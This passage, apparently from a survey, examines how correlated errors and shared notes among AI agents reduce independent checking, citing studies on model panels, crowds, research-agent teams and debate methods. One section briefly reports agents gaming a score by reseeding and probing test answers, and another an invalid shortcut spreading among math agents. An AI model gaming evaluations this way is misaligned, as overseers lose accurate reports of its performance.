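Voting across many models does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that, in the test described in the first section, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. So on about nine in ten of the questions that the vote got wrong, some model had given the right answer, but the vote did not show which one.

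### Counting the votes that are really there

The formula for effective voters, which the earlier sections used for small teams, puts a number on this overlap. It comes from the variance of an average. If n agents have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent agents would have variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

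m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so n correlated agents reduce random error as much as m independent ones. Nine agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/5, or 1.8 independent votes. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Agents | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The middle column is close to what Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured for nine models from seven developers. Without seeing each other's answers, the models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of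 the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

The models' errors will correlate somewhat because some sentences are harder than others. To estimate this effect, Kohli grouped the items by how much human readers had disagreed and shuffled each model's errors within each group. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation. Sentences that are hard for models but easy for people could explain more.

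Using models from different companies did not make their votes independent. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using only the best model from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, and asking the models to reason step by step also reduced it, to 1.94.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas Kohli estimates that unanimous independent judges would have been wrong roughly 0.02% of the time. On the 681 items where at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Those items still included about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, or 90%, nearly the same share as for the three independent agents at the start of this section. To find those errors, a supervisor would have had to check more than two thirds of all the items. Some of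 the errors are matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human readers were divided.

Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human readers' answers. These panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the same readers define the right answer, but it still suggests that people's errors are less alike than those of language models, at least until people see each other's answers.

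### People who see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see each other's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six questions with numerical answers, such as how many murders the Swiss police registered in 2006. Every student estimated each answer five times, alone at a computer. Between attempts, students saw the group's average on some questions, everybody's estimates on others, and no information about the others' estimates on the rest. The researchers paid for accuracy, so nobody had a financial reason to agree with the others.

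When students saw other people's estimates, their own became much more alike. The group's collective estimate hardly improved, yet these students reported more confidence than those who hadn't seen others' estimates. The estimates also shifted so that the true value lay nearer the edge of the group's range instead of near the middle.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how these effects fit together. With errors measured as squared distances,

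average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the estimates.

Suppose the true number is 200 and four people guess 100, 160, 220 and 280. Each then sees the average, 190, and moves nine tenths of the way toward it.

| | Estimates | Error of the average | Spread | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100, 160, 220, 280 | 100 | 4,500 | 4,600 |
| After | 181, 187, 193, 199 | 100 | 45 | 145 |

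All four people are now closer to the truth, but their average is as wrong as before. Anyone who uses the range of estimates to judge the uncertainty will now wrongly conclude that the answer lies between 181 and 199.

Later studies qualified the claim that social influence undermines a crowd. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that influence is not generally good or bad, because its effect depends on how varied and accurate the initial estimates are. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that a simple average is a poor guide when a few people make enormous overestimates, as happened in Zurich, where the average first guess for the number of murders was 838 and the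 true figure was 198. A group can then do better if some members have more influence than others, since those members are unlikely to be the ones who made the wild guesses. If the estimates are spread more evenly, equal influence works better.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed six experiments, including the one in Zurich. The spread of estimates fell in 90% of 2,236 trials. By the identity above, when the spread falls, the gap between the average member's error and the group's error shrinks. People who revised their estimates were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose average became less accurate. The exception was groups in which one central person had far more influence than the rest, where members were about as likely to lose accuracy as to gain it when the group's average got worse.

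Someone who will act on one member's estimate has good reason to let the members discuss their estimates first. But estimates collected before the discussion are better for judging how far the group could be from the truth, because the spread that remains afterwards mostly reflects how much the members have moved toward each other.

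## What happens when research agents share their findings

The students in Zurich were all estimating the same numbers, so each estimate could serve as a check on the others. Much research is instead a search for the best option. For example, a team that wants a better recipe for training a language model tries many and keeps the best one, no matter how many fail. In such a search, an agent wastes time if it repeats a colleague's failed experiment, and a shared log of results prevents this.

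Suppose that one of 20 settings works and that four agents have time to test five settings each. If they work separately and pick at random, each agent has a one in four chance of finding the working setting, so the team finds it with probability

1 − (3/4)⁴ = 68%.

If they record their tests in a shared log and skip whatever is already there, they cover all 20 settings and always find it.

Suppose one agent reports that a setting works, and the team wants to check. Before any test, the setting is as likely to work as not. A test is positive for 90% of the settings that work and for 10% of those that don't, so each independent positive result multiplies the odds that the setting works by 9. After four such results, the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. But if the other three agents copy the first agent's test program from the log, they also copy any fault in it, and their results will match the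 first whether or not the setting works. The odds are then still 9 to 1, which leaves a one in ten chance that the setting doesn't work.

A shared log can therefore speed up a search while making checks of the findings less reliable. Most studies of research agents score the best result a team finds. This measures search, so their results don't carry over to checking.

### When everyone follows the best clue

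Sharing can also harm a search if all the agents act on the same conclusion. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) analyzes a case with eight searchers and sixteen boxes, one of which holds a prize. Each searcher receives one clue and may open one box. The clue names the right box 20% of the time and otherwise names one of the other fifteen at random.

| What the searchers do | Different boxes opened, on average | Chance that someone finds the prize |
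|---|---|---|
| Each opens the box its own clue names | 6.2 | 83.2% |
| They pool the clues and all open the most likely box | 1 | 38.3% |
| They pool the clues and open the eight most likely boxes | 8 | 85.9% |
| They pool the clues, each chooses for itself, and finders split the prize | 2.7 | 59.9% |
| They ignore the clues and open eight different boxes | 8 | 50.0% |

Pooling raises the chance that the group's best guess is right from 20%, with a single clue, to 38.3%, so a group that could open only one box should pool. Pooling does worse in the second row because all eight searchers use their attempts on the same guess, and even searchers with no clues do better by spreading out.

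A little conformity is also harmful here. If one of the eight searchers ignores its own clue and opens the group's favourite box, the chance of success falls from 83.2% to 79.1%, and it falls further with each searcher that does the same. At least one clue already points to the favourite, so somebody would have opened it anyway, and the group loses the conforming searcher's own guess.

This calculation assumes independent clues, but Nakajima also considers searchers who copy their clues from a common source, as agents built on the same model might. Searchers who each follow their own clue then open fewer different boxes, so a coordinator who spreads them out gains more. The paradox depends on weak clues, however. If clues stay equally reliable as the numbers of boxes and searchers grow, the pooled guess becomes almost certain to be right and the searchers have no reason to spread out. Research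 on an open problem is probably closer to the case with weak clues, at least at the beginning.

### Zollman's scientific communities

In Nakajima's example each searcher acts once. Scientists act repeatedly and learn from each other's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman brought a family of models of this process to the philosophy of science, which Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) describe in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*. Each scientist chooses between two treatments, A and B. B is slightly better, but none of them know this. In every round, each scientist gives some patients the treatment they currently believe is better, sees their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. The community eventually agrees, either on B or wrongly on A.

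Scientists who wrongly agree that a treatment is worse can stay wrong because they stop testing it. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 55%, and two doctors each try B on ten patients. Each doctor gives up on B if it cured fewer than half of the patients they know about. If the doctors don't share results, each has a 26% chance of giving up, and there is a 7% chance that both do. If they pool their results, there is a 25% chance that B cured fewer than half of the 20 patients, in which case both give up. They then get no new data on B that could correct the mistake.

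When the doctors work separately, exactly one of them gives up on B in 39% of cases, and that doctor's patients receive the worse treatment until the doctors compare results. A community that communicates less may be more likely to reach the right answer but take longer to do so. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) conclude similarly in *A Society of Researchers* that communities of AI agents that share every result immediately tend to converge early, sometimes on the wrong answer.

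The doctors in the example are honest and have no wish to agree. Weatherall and O'Connor add such a wish. In their version, a scientist with a neighbours using A and b neighbours using B values treatment A at

k · (a − b) + the cure rate it expects from A,

and values B in the same way with a and b exchanged. The number k measures the pull of conformity. Suppose k is 0.02 and all four neighbours use A. A scientist who expects B to cure 55% and A to cure 50% then values A at 0.58 and B at 0.47. It uses A while believing that B is better, and its neighbours never see the data that might have changed their minds.

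In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, conformity generally made scientific communities less likely to reach the truth, and in some networks it left them permanently split. Zollman had argued that conformity can help, using a model in which each agent starts with fairly reliable private information and then adopts the majority opinion of its neighbours. Conformity helps in that model because it pools independent opinions, as in Condorcet's argument for majority voting. Weatherall and O'Connor's simulated scientists don't start out well informed, and they can already share their data, so copying each other's choices adds little.

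### Starting points against networks

These models do not show how agents built on language models behave, and experiments with people have contradicted a prediction of this kind. In a simulation by Lazer and Friedman, groups with fewer connections did better on complex problems because they kept a wider variety of solutions. When Mason and Watts tried a similar search with people in 2012, the better-connected groups did better. Mason and Watts suggested that people preserve enough variety because they copy each other only partly and with errors.

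He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, repeated the search with sixteen copies of a language model, gpt-oss-120b. The agents explored a map of hidden payoffs for 15 rounds, and each saw all the earlier choices and payoffs of three neighbours. By default, the agents tended to start at the centre of the map, and better-connected groups did not earn significantly more. When the prompt told the agents to pick their first location at random, the better-connected groups did earn more. This one-sentence instruction also raised the average payoff by more than three times the difference between the networks.

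The agents apparently needed different experiences before sharing could help them. The test scores agents on the sum of all payoffs, though, so an agent gains by moving quickly to a good spot that a neighbour has found. Copying would help less if only the best discovery counted.

### Nine researchers and a forum

Anthropic ran into the same problem with starting points when it used agents to run real experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about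 $18,000.

Wen and colleagues gave each agent on one team a different, loosely worded research direction and gave another team no directions. To see how varied the ideas were, they had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families of methods. The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents with directions continued to propose varied methods, improved faster and ended with a higher score.

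The comparison does not show whether the forum, where the agents posted their findings, caused this loss of variety. The forum was part of the standard equipment, along with a store for sharing code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* also lists the forum among the tools that each agent received, and explains that the different prompts were meant to stop the agents from pursuing near-identical ideas. The comparison therefore varied where the agents started, not whether they communicated. To measure the effect of the forum, Wen and colleagues would have needed teams without one.

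Other observations suggest that agents with the same model and instructions produce similar ideas even without a forum, though a forum may make them converge faster. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool also leaned heavily toward self-training. In another experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Asaria and colleagues cite a study of 4,000 research ideas from language models in which about 95% were duplicates.

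### A high score is not a confirmed result

The nine agents were searching, so their agreement was not meant as evidence. It would have been weak evidence anyway, because they could read each other's findings and download each other's code. If all nine ran the winning method and got the same score, that would confirm that the code runs but not that the method is good.

Trying many variants also inflates the score of the best one. Suppose 900 variants are equally good and chance moves each measured score by about one point (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring variant will look about 3.2 points better than it is. Some of Anthropic's agents exploited this by trying many random starting values, keeping the highest-scoring model and using it to train the next one. Others worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

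All nine agents had tuned their methods on the same data, so their agreement on the forum could not replace tests on new data. Wen and colleagues therefore took two methods that the agents had found for judging which of two chat replies is better and tested them on mathematics and programming. One method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming. In a trial with a much larger model on Anthropic's production systems, one of the best methods gained half a point, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

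### What a shared record adds to a search

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) comes closer to testing sharing itself. The researchers built a team of nine agents that propose experiments, criticise each other's proposals before running them, and keep a common record of results, failures and the best model so far. The agents also sort themselves into smaller teams and reorganise when progress stops. The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, keeping the budget for experiments the same. In the "isolated" version, no agent could see what the others did.

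Three of the tasks come from biology, and higher scores are better. The agents must determine whether a drug blocks a channel in the heart, how cells communicate, and how strongly drugs bind to proteins in the blood. The fourth task is to improve the training of a small language model. Its score is the number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of new text, so lower is better.

| Version | Heart channel | Cell communication | Blood proteins | Language model (lower is better) |
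|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.9777 |
| No comments on each other's work | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 | 0.9814 |
| Teams fixed at the start | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 | 0.9833 |
| No specialised analysts | 0.738 | 0.858 | 0.813 | 0.9817 |
| Isolated agents | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 | 0.9833 |

The full system beat the isolated agents on all four tasks. On the language model task, which started at a score of 0.998, the isolated agents achieved about 72% of the full system's improvement. On the cell communication task, they did less than half as well.

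The table doesn't show that the shared record caused the difference, because the isolated agents also had no comments and couldn't reorganise into teams. On the language model, agents that kept the record and the comments but stayed in fixed teams ended at 0.9833, the same as the isolated agents. On the heart and blood tasks, agents that shared results without commenting on them did worse than agents that shared nothing. The table gives a single figure for each case, without a margin of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

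Another comparison suggests that a record of failures is not enough. Gao and colleagues gave the full team and a single agent the best model from 50 earlier experiments and a list of the directions that had already failed. The team found seven improvements in 93 experiments. The single agent found none in 100, because it kept adjusting settings already close to their best values. The comparison limited the number of experiments but not tokens, and the team used more tokens.

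When no single score can rank findings, agents need another way to decide which ones to share. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) had agents explore data on three groups of cancer patients and submit reports to a panel of other agents. The best-rated reports in each round went into an archive that every agent could search. Asaria and colleagues cite a test of this kind of design in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced findings that were better and more novel than those of independent agents with the same budget.

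Sharing reviewed reports is useful for a search, but the review is a weak check because reviewers can only read the code behind a report, not run it. Rejected reports remain in their authors' private memories, so an agent that reads the archive sees the findings that reviewers accepted and may never learn that another agent looked for the same effect and found nothing.

### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

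The largest apparent gain from sharing comes from Anthropic's search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Forty-five copies of Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum, received the same instructions and could look anywhere. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Anthropic compared this team with agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

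| | Team with a forum | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The team of agents found about three times as many flaws per token as the agents working separately. But Anthropic had confined the separate agents to core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods were about equally efficient. So the team's advantage may come from its freedom to choose where to look, which separate agents could also be given. The team's agents did build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaws, and Anthropic expects such coordination to work better than separate agents in the future.

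The team found 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, or 57%. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the core directories, its roughly 130 finds there imply a total of about 230, about 90 of which neither group found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The true number of missed flaws is probably higher, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. The estimate is possible only because the two groups searched separately. Agents that skip whatever is already on the forum never find the same flaw twice, so their results can't be used to estimate how many they have missed.

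### Ten short attempts against one long one

Separate attempts did best in a search for mathematical formulas. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 100 problems. In each, the agents saw a few measurements and had to propose the formula that produced them. Every design they compared used 50 replies per problem. The score rises by 1 when the error on new data shrinks tenfold.

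Ten separate attempts of five replies each scored 0.70 higher on average than one attempt of 50 replies, which corresponds to an error about five times smaller. The ten attempts did better on 86 problems, worse on 11 and the same on three. The gain was very uneven, with a median of only 0.11, and the ten attempts beat a simple guess of the average value on only 38 problems. The design doesn't separate the effect of more fresh starts from the effect of shorter attempts, which leave less time to get stuck.

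Shi and colleagues then compared five agents that worked separately with five that could read each other's replies, over ten rounds. In a ring, where each agent reads the latest reply of the one before it, the score was 0.33 lower than for separate agents, which means roughly twice the error. When every agent read all the others, or when one central agent exchanged replies with the rest, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The ring's agents typically proposed two different formulas per problem, compared with eight or nine for separate agents. But Shi and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of formulas and the score, so the lack of variety may not explain the ring's lower score.

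The comparison also depended on how the team chose its final formula. The next table shows the score of agents that read everyone's findings minus the score of agents that worked separately, for the same sets of proposed formulas.

| How the team picks its final formula | Effect of reading everyone |
|---|---|
| Best fit to the known measurements, from any round | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| Best fit, from the last round only | −0.75 |
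| Most common formula in the last round | −0.78 |
| Most common formula in any round | −0.59 |

Under the first rule, a good formula stays in the record even if the agents later abandon it, so conversation does little harm. Conversation does a lot of harm when the most common formula is chosen, because agents who read each other may repeat a formula they didn't reach independently, which makes repetition weaker evidence. Repetition doesn't fully explain the harm, because picking the best fit from the last round was about as bad. Agents that read everyone's work apparently ended with worse formulas than they had proposed earlier.

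Most research has no equivalent of the first rule. The team could rank its formulas because software could compare each one's predictions with measurements, but a team deciding whether a drug trial was biased has no similar way to rank its answers.

### Separate work that nobody compares

Agents that work separately can't catch each other's errors unless someone compares their results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models on six kinds of practical task, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. In their "independent" teams, the software joined the agents' outputs together without a vote or a check for contradictions. These teams completed 37.0% of the tasks, compared with 46.6% for a single agent with the same total budget, 47.7% for teams that debated and 46.3% for teams with a coordinating agent.

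The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work that errors cause, estimated from the tokens in the agents' transcripts, so they are weaker evidence against separation than they appear. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Error amplification also had no clear effect on success once the researchers accounted for how efficiently each team worked.

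Each independent agent had a smaller budget than the single agent, and nothing in the design could stop their errors from reaching the output. It was as if the three medical analysts had pasted their results into one long document and their supervisor had never noticed the difference between them. The experiment didn't test a supervisor who compares separate analyses, so it is not evidence against that approach.

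### Labs that tested the same claim without talking

Asaria and colleagues describe a case in which agents did check a claim separately. Their system, Research City, has about ten thousand agents. A few hundred of them lead projects and compete for computing time. Some of these leaders are sceptics, whose role is to repeat or refute other projects. The sceptics never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

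One lab reported a small saving from "growing" a language model, which means training a small model first and then enlarging it. The lab couldn't say whether the computing used to train the small model should count against the saving. A second, independent lab rebuilt the whole procedure, including the training data, and counted that computing in the total. It also trained an ordinary model from scratch for comparison, which scored quite differently from the first lab's. The second lab therefore measured the effect against its own comparison model and found an advantage more than twice as large, equivalent to reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing.

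Several other labs tested the claim without communicating, and their answers differed. The disagreement is useful to the person who runs the city, who has opened a new round of funding to settle it. If the labs had all started from the first lab's code and data, they might have agreed, leaving no reason to look again.

The case is an example of how separate checks can work, but it doesn't measure how well they work. Nobody knows yet which labs are right, and Asaria and colleagues have not run the same test with labs that communicate with each other. The labs also draw on a common library, where the papers from one round become background for the next, so they can share a mistaken assumption without exchanging messages.

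### Proofs, programs and data

How much a result needs separate checking depends on what else can expose a mistake in it. Formal proofs are at one extreme, because a program such as Lean can check every step. If three agents share notes and all come to believe a false intermediate claim, they may waste days on it, but the program will reject every proof that relies on the claim without proving it. The program applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the proof or what they had read, so a second agent that derives the theorem separately adds almost nothing to our confidence that the proof is valid.

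The proof checker does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero. If a problem carelessly asks for a number x such that x/x is not 1, then x = 0 is a trivial solution, and the proof checker will correctly accept it. Agents that share one translation of a problem also share any such mistake in it, so it still helps to translate the problem a second time independently. Grading software can also have gaps. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, describes a 2026 case study by Google DeepMind in which an invalid shortcut spread through the shared library of a team of 100 agents working on mathematical problems.

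Security flaws and trained models lie in between. An agent that reports a flaw can often supply an input that makes the program fail, and anyone can run the program on that input. Anyone can also test a trained model on data that its developers never used. Both checks rely on new evidence about the result, and it matters little whether the checker has read the original agent's notes.

Running a data analysis usually doesn't reveal its errors. If the analysts treat pounds as kilograms, their program still runs and produces a plausible number, and running it again gives the same number. To find the error, someone has to return to the raw data and decide again which records to exclude, which units to assume and which patients to compare. An agent that has read the first analysis will probably repeat some of those choices without noticing that they were choices. In experiments, a chance result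 can also mislead an analyst who makes no mistakes. Correcting that requires new measurements, because a separate analysis of the same data would contain the same chance result.

### Errors with and without shared notes

None of these studies compares how often research agents reach false conclusions with and without shared notes. *AutoScientists* and *The Weight of Teamwork* compare agents that can see each other's work with agents that cannot, but they score the quality of the best or final result. Wen and colleagues gave all their agents a forum, so they had no group without one. Research City keeps its checkers apart and has no comparison group of checkers that communicate. Kim, Gu and colleagues count failures on ordinary tasks, and nobody compared the outputs.

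A direct test would need research tasks with known flaws, such as medical datasets that each include one hospital's data in the wrong units. It would also need to record more than the team's final answer. Suppose that each of three analysts, working separately, notices the flaw 30% of the time. A majority vote would then be right for 21.6% of the datasets, but at least one analyst would notice the flaw in 65.7%, giving the supervisor either a correct majority or a dissenting result.

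Now suppose the analysts share notes, and whenever at least one of them notices the flaw, the team agrees unanimously, half the time on the corrected result and half the time on the wrong one. The team's answer is then right in 32.9% of the datasets, up from 21.6% when the analysts worked apart. But in the other 67.1%, the supervisor receives three matching wrong results and no warning, compared with 34.3% before. A researcher who recorded only how often the team was right would conclude that sharing notes had helped.

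## Ways to let agents talk without losing independent answers

If the software had kept the result each of the three analysts reached before sharing notes, their supervisor could still have had a warning. Keeping those results is the simplest of several remedies for lost independence. The others change what the agents bring to the discussion, whose messages they read during it, or how the software counts their answers at the end.

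### Writing an answer before reading one

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Voting or Consensus?* that when agents speak in turn, later ones often refine the first agent's answer instead of proposing their own. They tried several ways to prevent this, using three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert, on multi-step questions. A similarity score compares the texts of the agents' final answers, with 1 meaning the texts match.

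| What the agents do | Similarity of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Speak in turn | 0.888 | 58.3% |
| Each write a draft, then discuss | 0.870 | 62.8% |
| Each write a draft, then see only the previous round's answers | 0.845 | 65.7% |
| Speak in turn, with an instruction to be critical | 0.843 | 59.4% |
| Share reasoning but not answers | 0.916 | 51.9% |

Kaesberg and colleagues report a 3.3-point gain from separate drafts, although the averages in the table differ by 4.5 points. Telling agents to be critical made their answers as varied as the third method did, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. So variety alone probably doesn't explain the gains, and it may matter more that each agent works through the question on its own. The evidence comes from one small model and one set of questions, and it mainly supports the blind round, which most of the debates described so far already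 include.

They also compared two ways of ending a debate. Under a consensus rule, the agents talk until enough of them accept one answer, while under a voting rule they choose among several. Consensus scored 2.8 points higher on average on three tests of knowledge, and voting scored 13.2 points higher on three reasoning tasks, though nearly all of voting's lead came from two of those tasks. The rule was also not the only difference, because voting teams had to talk for three rounds first, while consensus teams stopped after 1.42 rounds on average. Voting is useful to a supervisor because the agents don't have to agree, so a disagreement can last to the end.

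### Choosing first answers that differ

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample ten blind answers and start the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible.

Suppose ten agents answer the tank problem. Six say 120 litres, which is correct, three say 110, and one forgets Tuesday's leak and says 160. The software selects five of these responses, starting with one of each answer. If it fills the other two places at random, 120 gets 49% of the places on average, down from 60% of the original responses. If 160 were correct, the selection would double its share and guarantee it a place, while five random picks would miss it half the time. The method therefore helps most on questions that most agents get wrong.

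The share of questions on which at least one of the five debaters started with the right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama3.1-8B. Accuracy improved much less. Averaged over six benchmarks, debates that started from varied answers beat a vote over five blind answers by 0.7 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama, while using about 30 answers per question instead of five.

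Zhu and colleagues prove that varied answers help, assuming that debates that start with more distinct answers succeed more often. In their ordinary debates, the correlation between starting variety and the gain from debate was positive but tiny (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). Selecting answers for variety also hides how common each answer was, so an operator who uses this method should keep all ten blind answers and their counts.

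### Debating only when the first answers differ

Another approach uses the blind answers to decide whether to debate. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), two teams built on different models each turn a written planning problem into mathematics and solve it. They debate only if one solution fails or the two give different optimal values. *HCP-MAD* (2026) also ends a debate between two agents when they agree, when they keep swapping answers, or when neither changes its answer. This approach saves tokens, and when agents agree from the start, they have still reached that agreement independently.

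The approach cannot catch an error that all the agents made. In the study by Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, Llama's three blind answers agreed on 127 of the 300 multi-step questions, and 61 of those shared answers were wrong. Debate would have corrected 17 of them but spoiled 18 right ones, so skipping it left one more answer correct. Asking the model to find a fault in its own answer did not separate the wrong answers from the right ones, since it changed its answer in all 127 cases, perhaps because the prompt demanded a reason why the answer might be wrong.

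Yoa and colleagues have a single leading agent answer first and consult a peer only if it gave a low probability to part of its answer. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, this method scored 87.2% with 1,100 tokens per problem, while a vote over seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200. But across two models, 14.5% of the leader's most confident answers were wrong, and no peer saw them. *iMAD* (2025) had a similar problem with its classifier for signs of hesitation, because wrong answers to short factual questions often sounded fluent and confident. With a single leader, there are also no other answers to compare with its own.

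### Fewer peers and fewer rounds

Sparse layouts slow the spread of answers, but only briefly. Suppose each of eight agents reads two peers per exchange. In a ring where agents read both neighbours, an agent's answer can reflect three blind answers after one exchange, five after two, and all eight after four. If the two peers are instead chosen at random for each exchange, an agent's answer can reflect about 6.2 blind answers on average after two exchanges.

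Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, tested such layouts with eight copies of GPT-4o-mini on five benchmarks.

| Layout | Rounds, including the blind one | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 14 | 76.3% | 57,300 |
| Links that software learned from practice questions | 14 | 76.3% | 57,600 |
| Two random peers | 14 | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| Two random peers | 3 | 77.3% | 12,400 |

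The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, but stopping early saved almost four fifths of the tokens. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, the short debate was more accurate than the long one on all three benchmarks, by up to 4 points. GPT-4.1 did worse with the short debate on two of the three. Wang and colleagues compared eleven methods, but none was a plain vote over the eight blind answers, so the study shows how to make debate use fewer tokens but not whether debate improves on such a vote.

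### Weighting peers by their confidence

An agent could also give more weight to peers that are more confident. The counting model of Choi and colleagues can show when this helps. The agent from before has weights of 3 and 2, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads five answers, three of them right, and each answer now adds its author's stated confidence instead of 1.

| Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
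|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 |

Stated confidence, like a confident tone, helps only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it does harm if it is lower. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round as long as more confident answers are more often right. A trap question can break this condition, because the agents that fall for it may be the most certain.

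They therefore trained their models to state confidence accurately. If w is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is proportional to log w when the answer is right and log(1 − w) when it is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of −0.61 if it states 0.7 and −0.93 if it states 0.95, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its reward. A further reward for right answers taught the agents to use their peers' confidence.

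| Method, average of six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over five blind answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| The same, with training to combine answers | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| The same, with training to state and use confidence as well | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Rewarding confidence added 2 points for Qwen and about 1 for Llama compared with similar training without that reward. The lead over the vote is harder to interpret, because the vote used untrained models and the training may also have improved the agents' blind answers.

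### Choosing which peers an agent reads

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, argue that confidence is too unreliable for this purpose and may strengthen conformity. After each round, their method instead compares the conclusions and reasoning of every pair of agents for similarity. A small trained controller uses these similarities to choose which peers each agent reads next, and another sets how random the agent's word choices will be. The controllers learn from questions with known answers, while the language models stay unchanged.

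| Method, with Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Tokens | Other questions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 16 answers | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| Debate with peers chosen by confidence | 63.5% | 43,200 | 67.2% | 26,500 |
| Debate with the trained controllers | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

The trained method scored 5.7 and 6.8 points higher than a vote that used more tokens, a much larger lead than debate had in most of the comparisons at equal compute. Removing the choice of peers reduced accuracy more than removing any other part of the method. Some of the lead may come from training on similar questions, which the voting models did not have.

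However, three agents that share a misconception produce the same similarity pattern as three agents that are right, so the controller can only learn which patterns tended to precede right answers in training. Wu and colleagues also tested the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it scored 62.6% on mathematics and ordinary debate scored 49.3%, but they did not include a vote in that comparison.

### Why stubborn agents are not the answer

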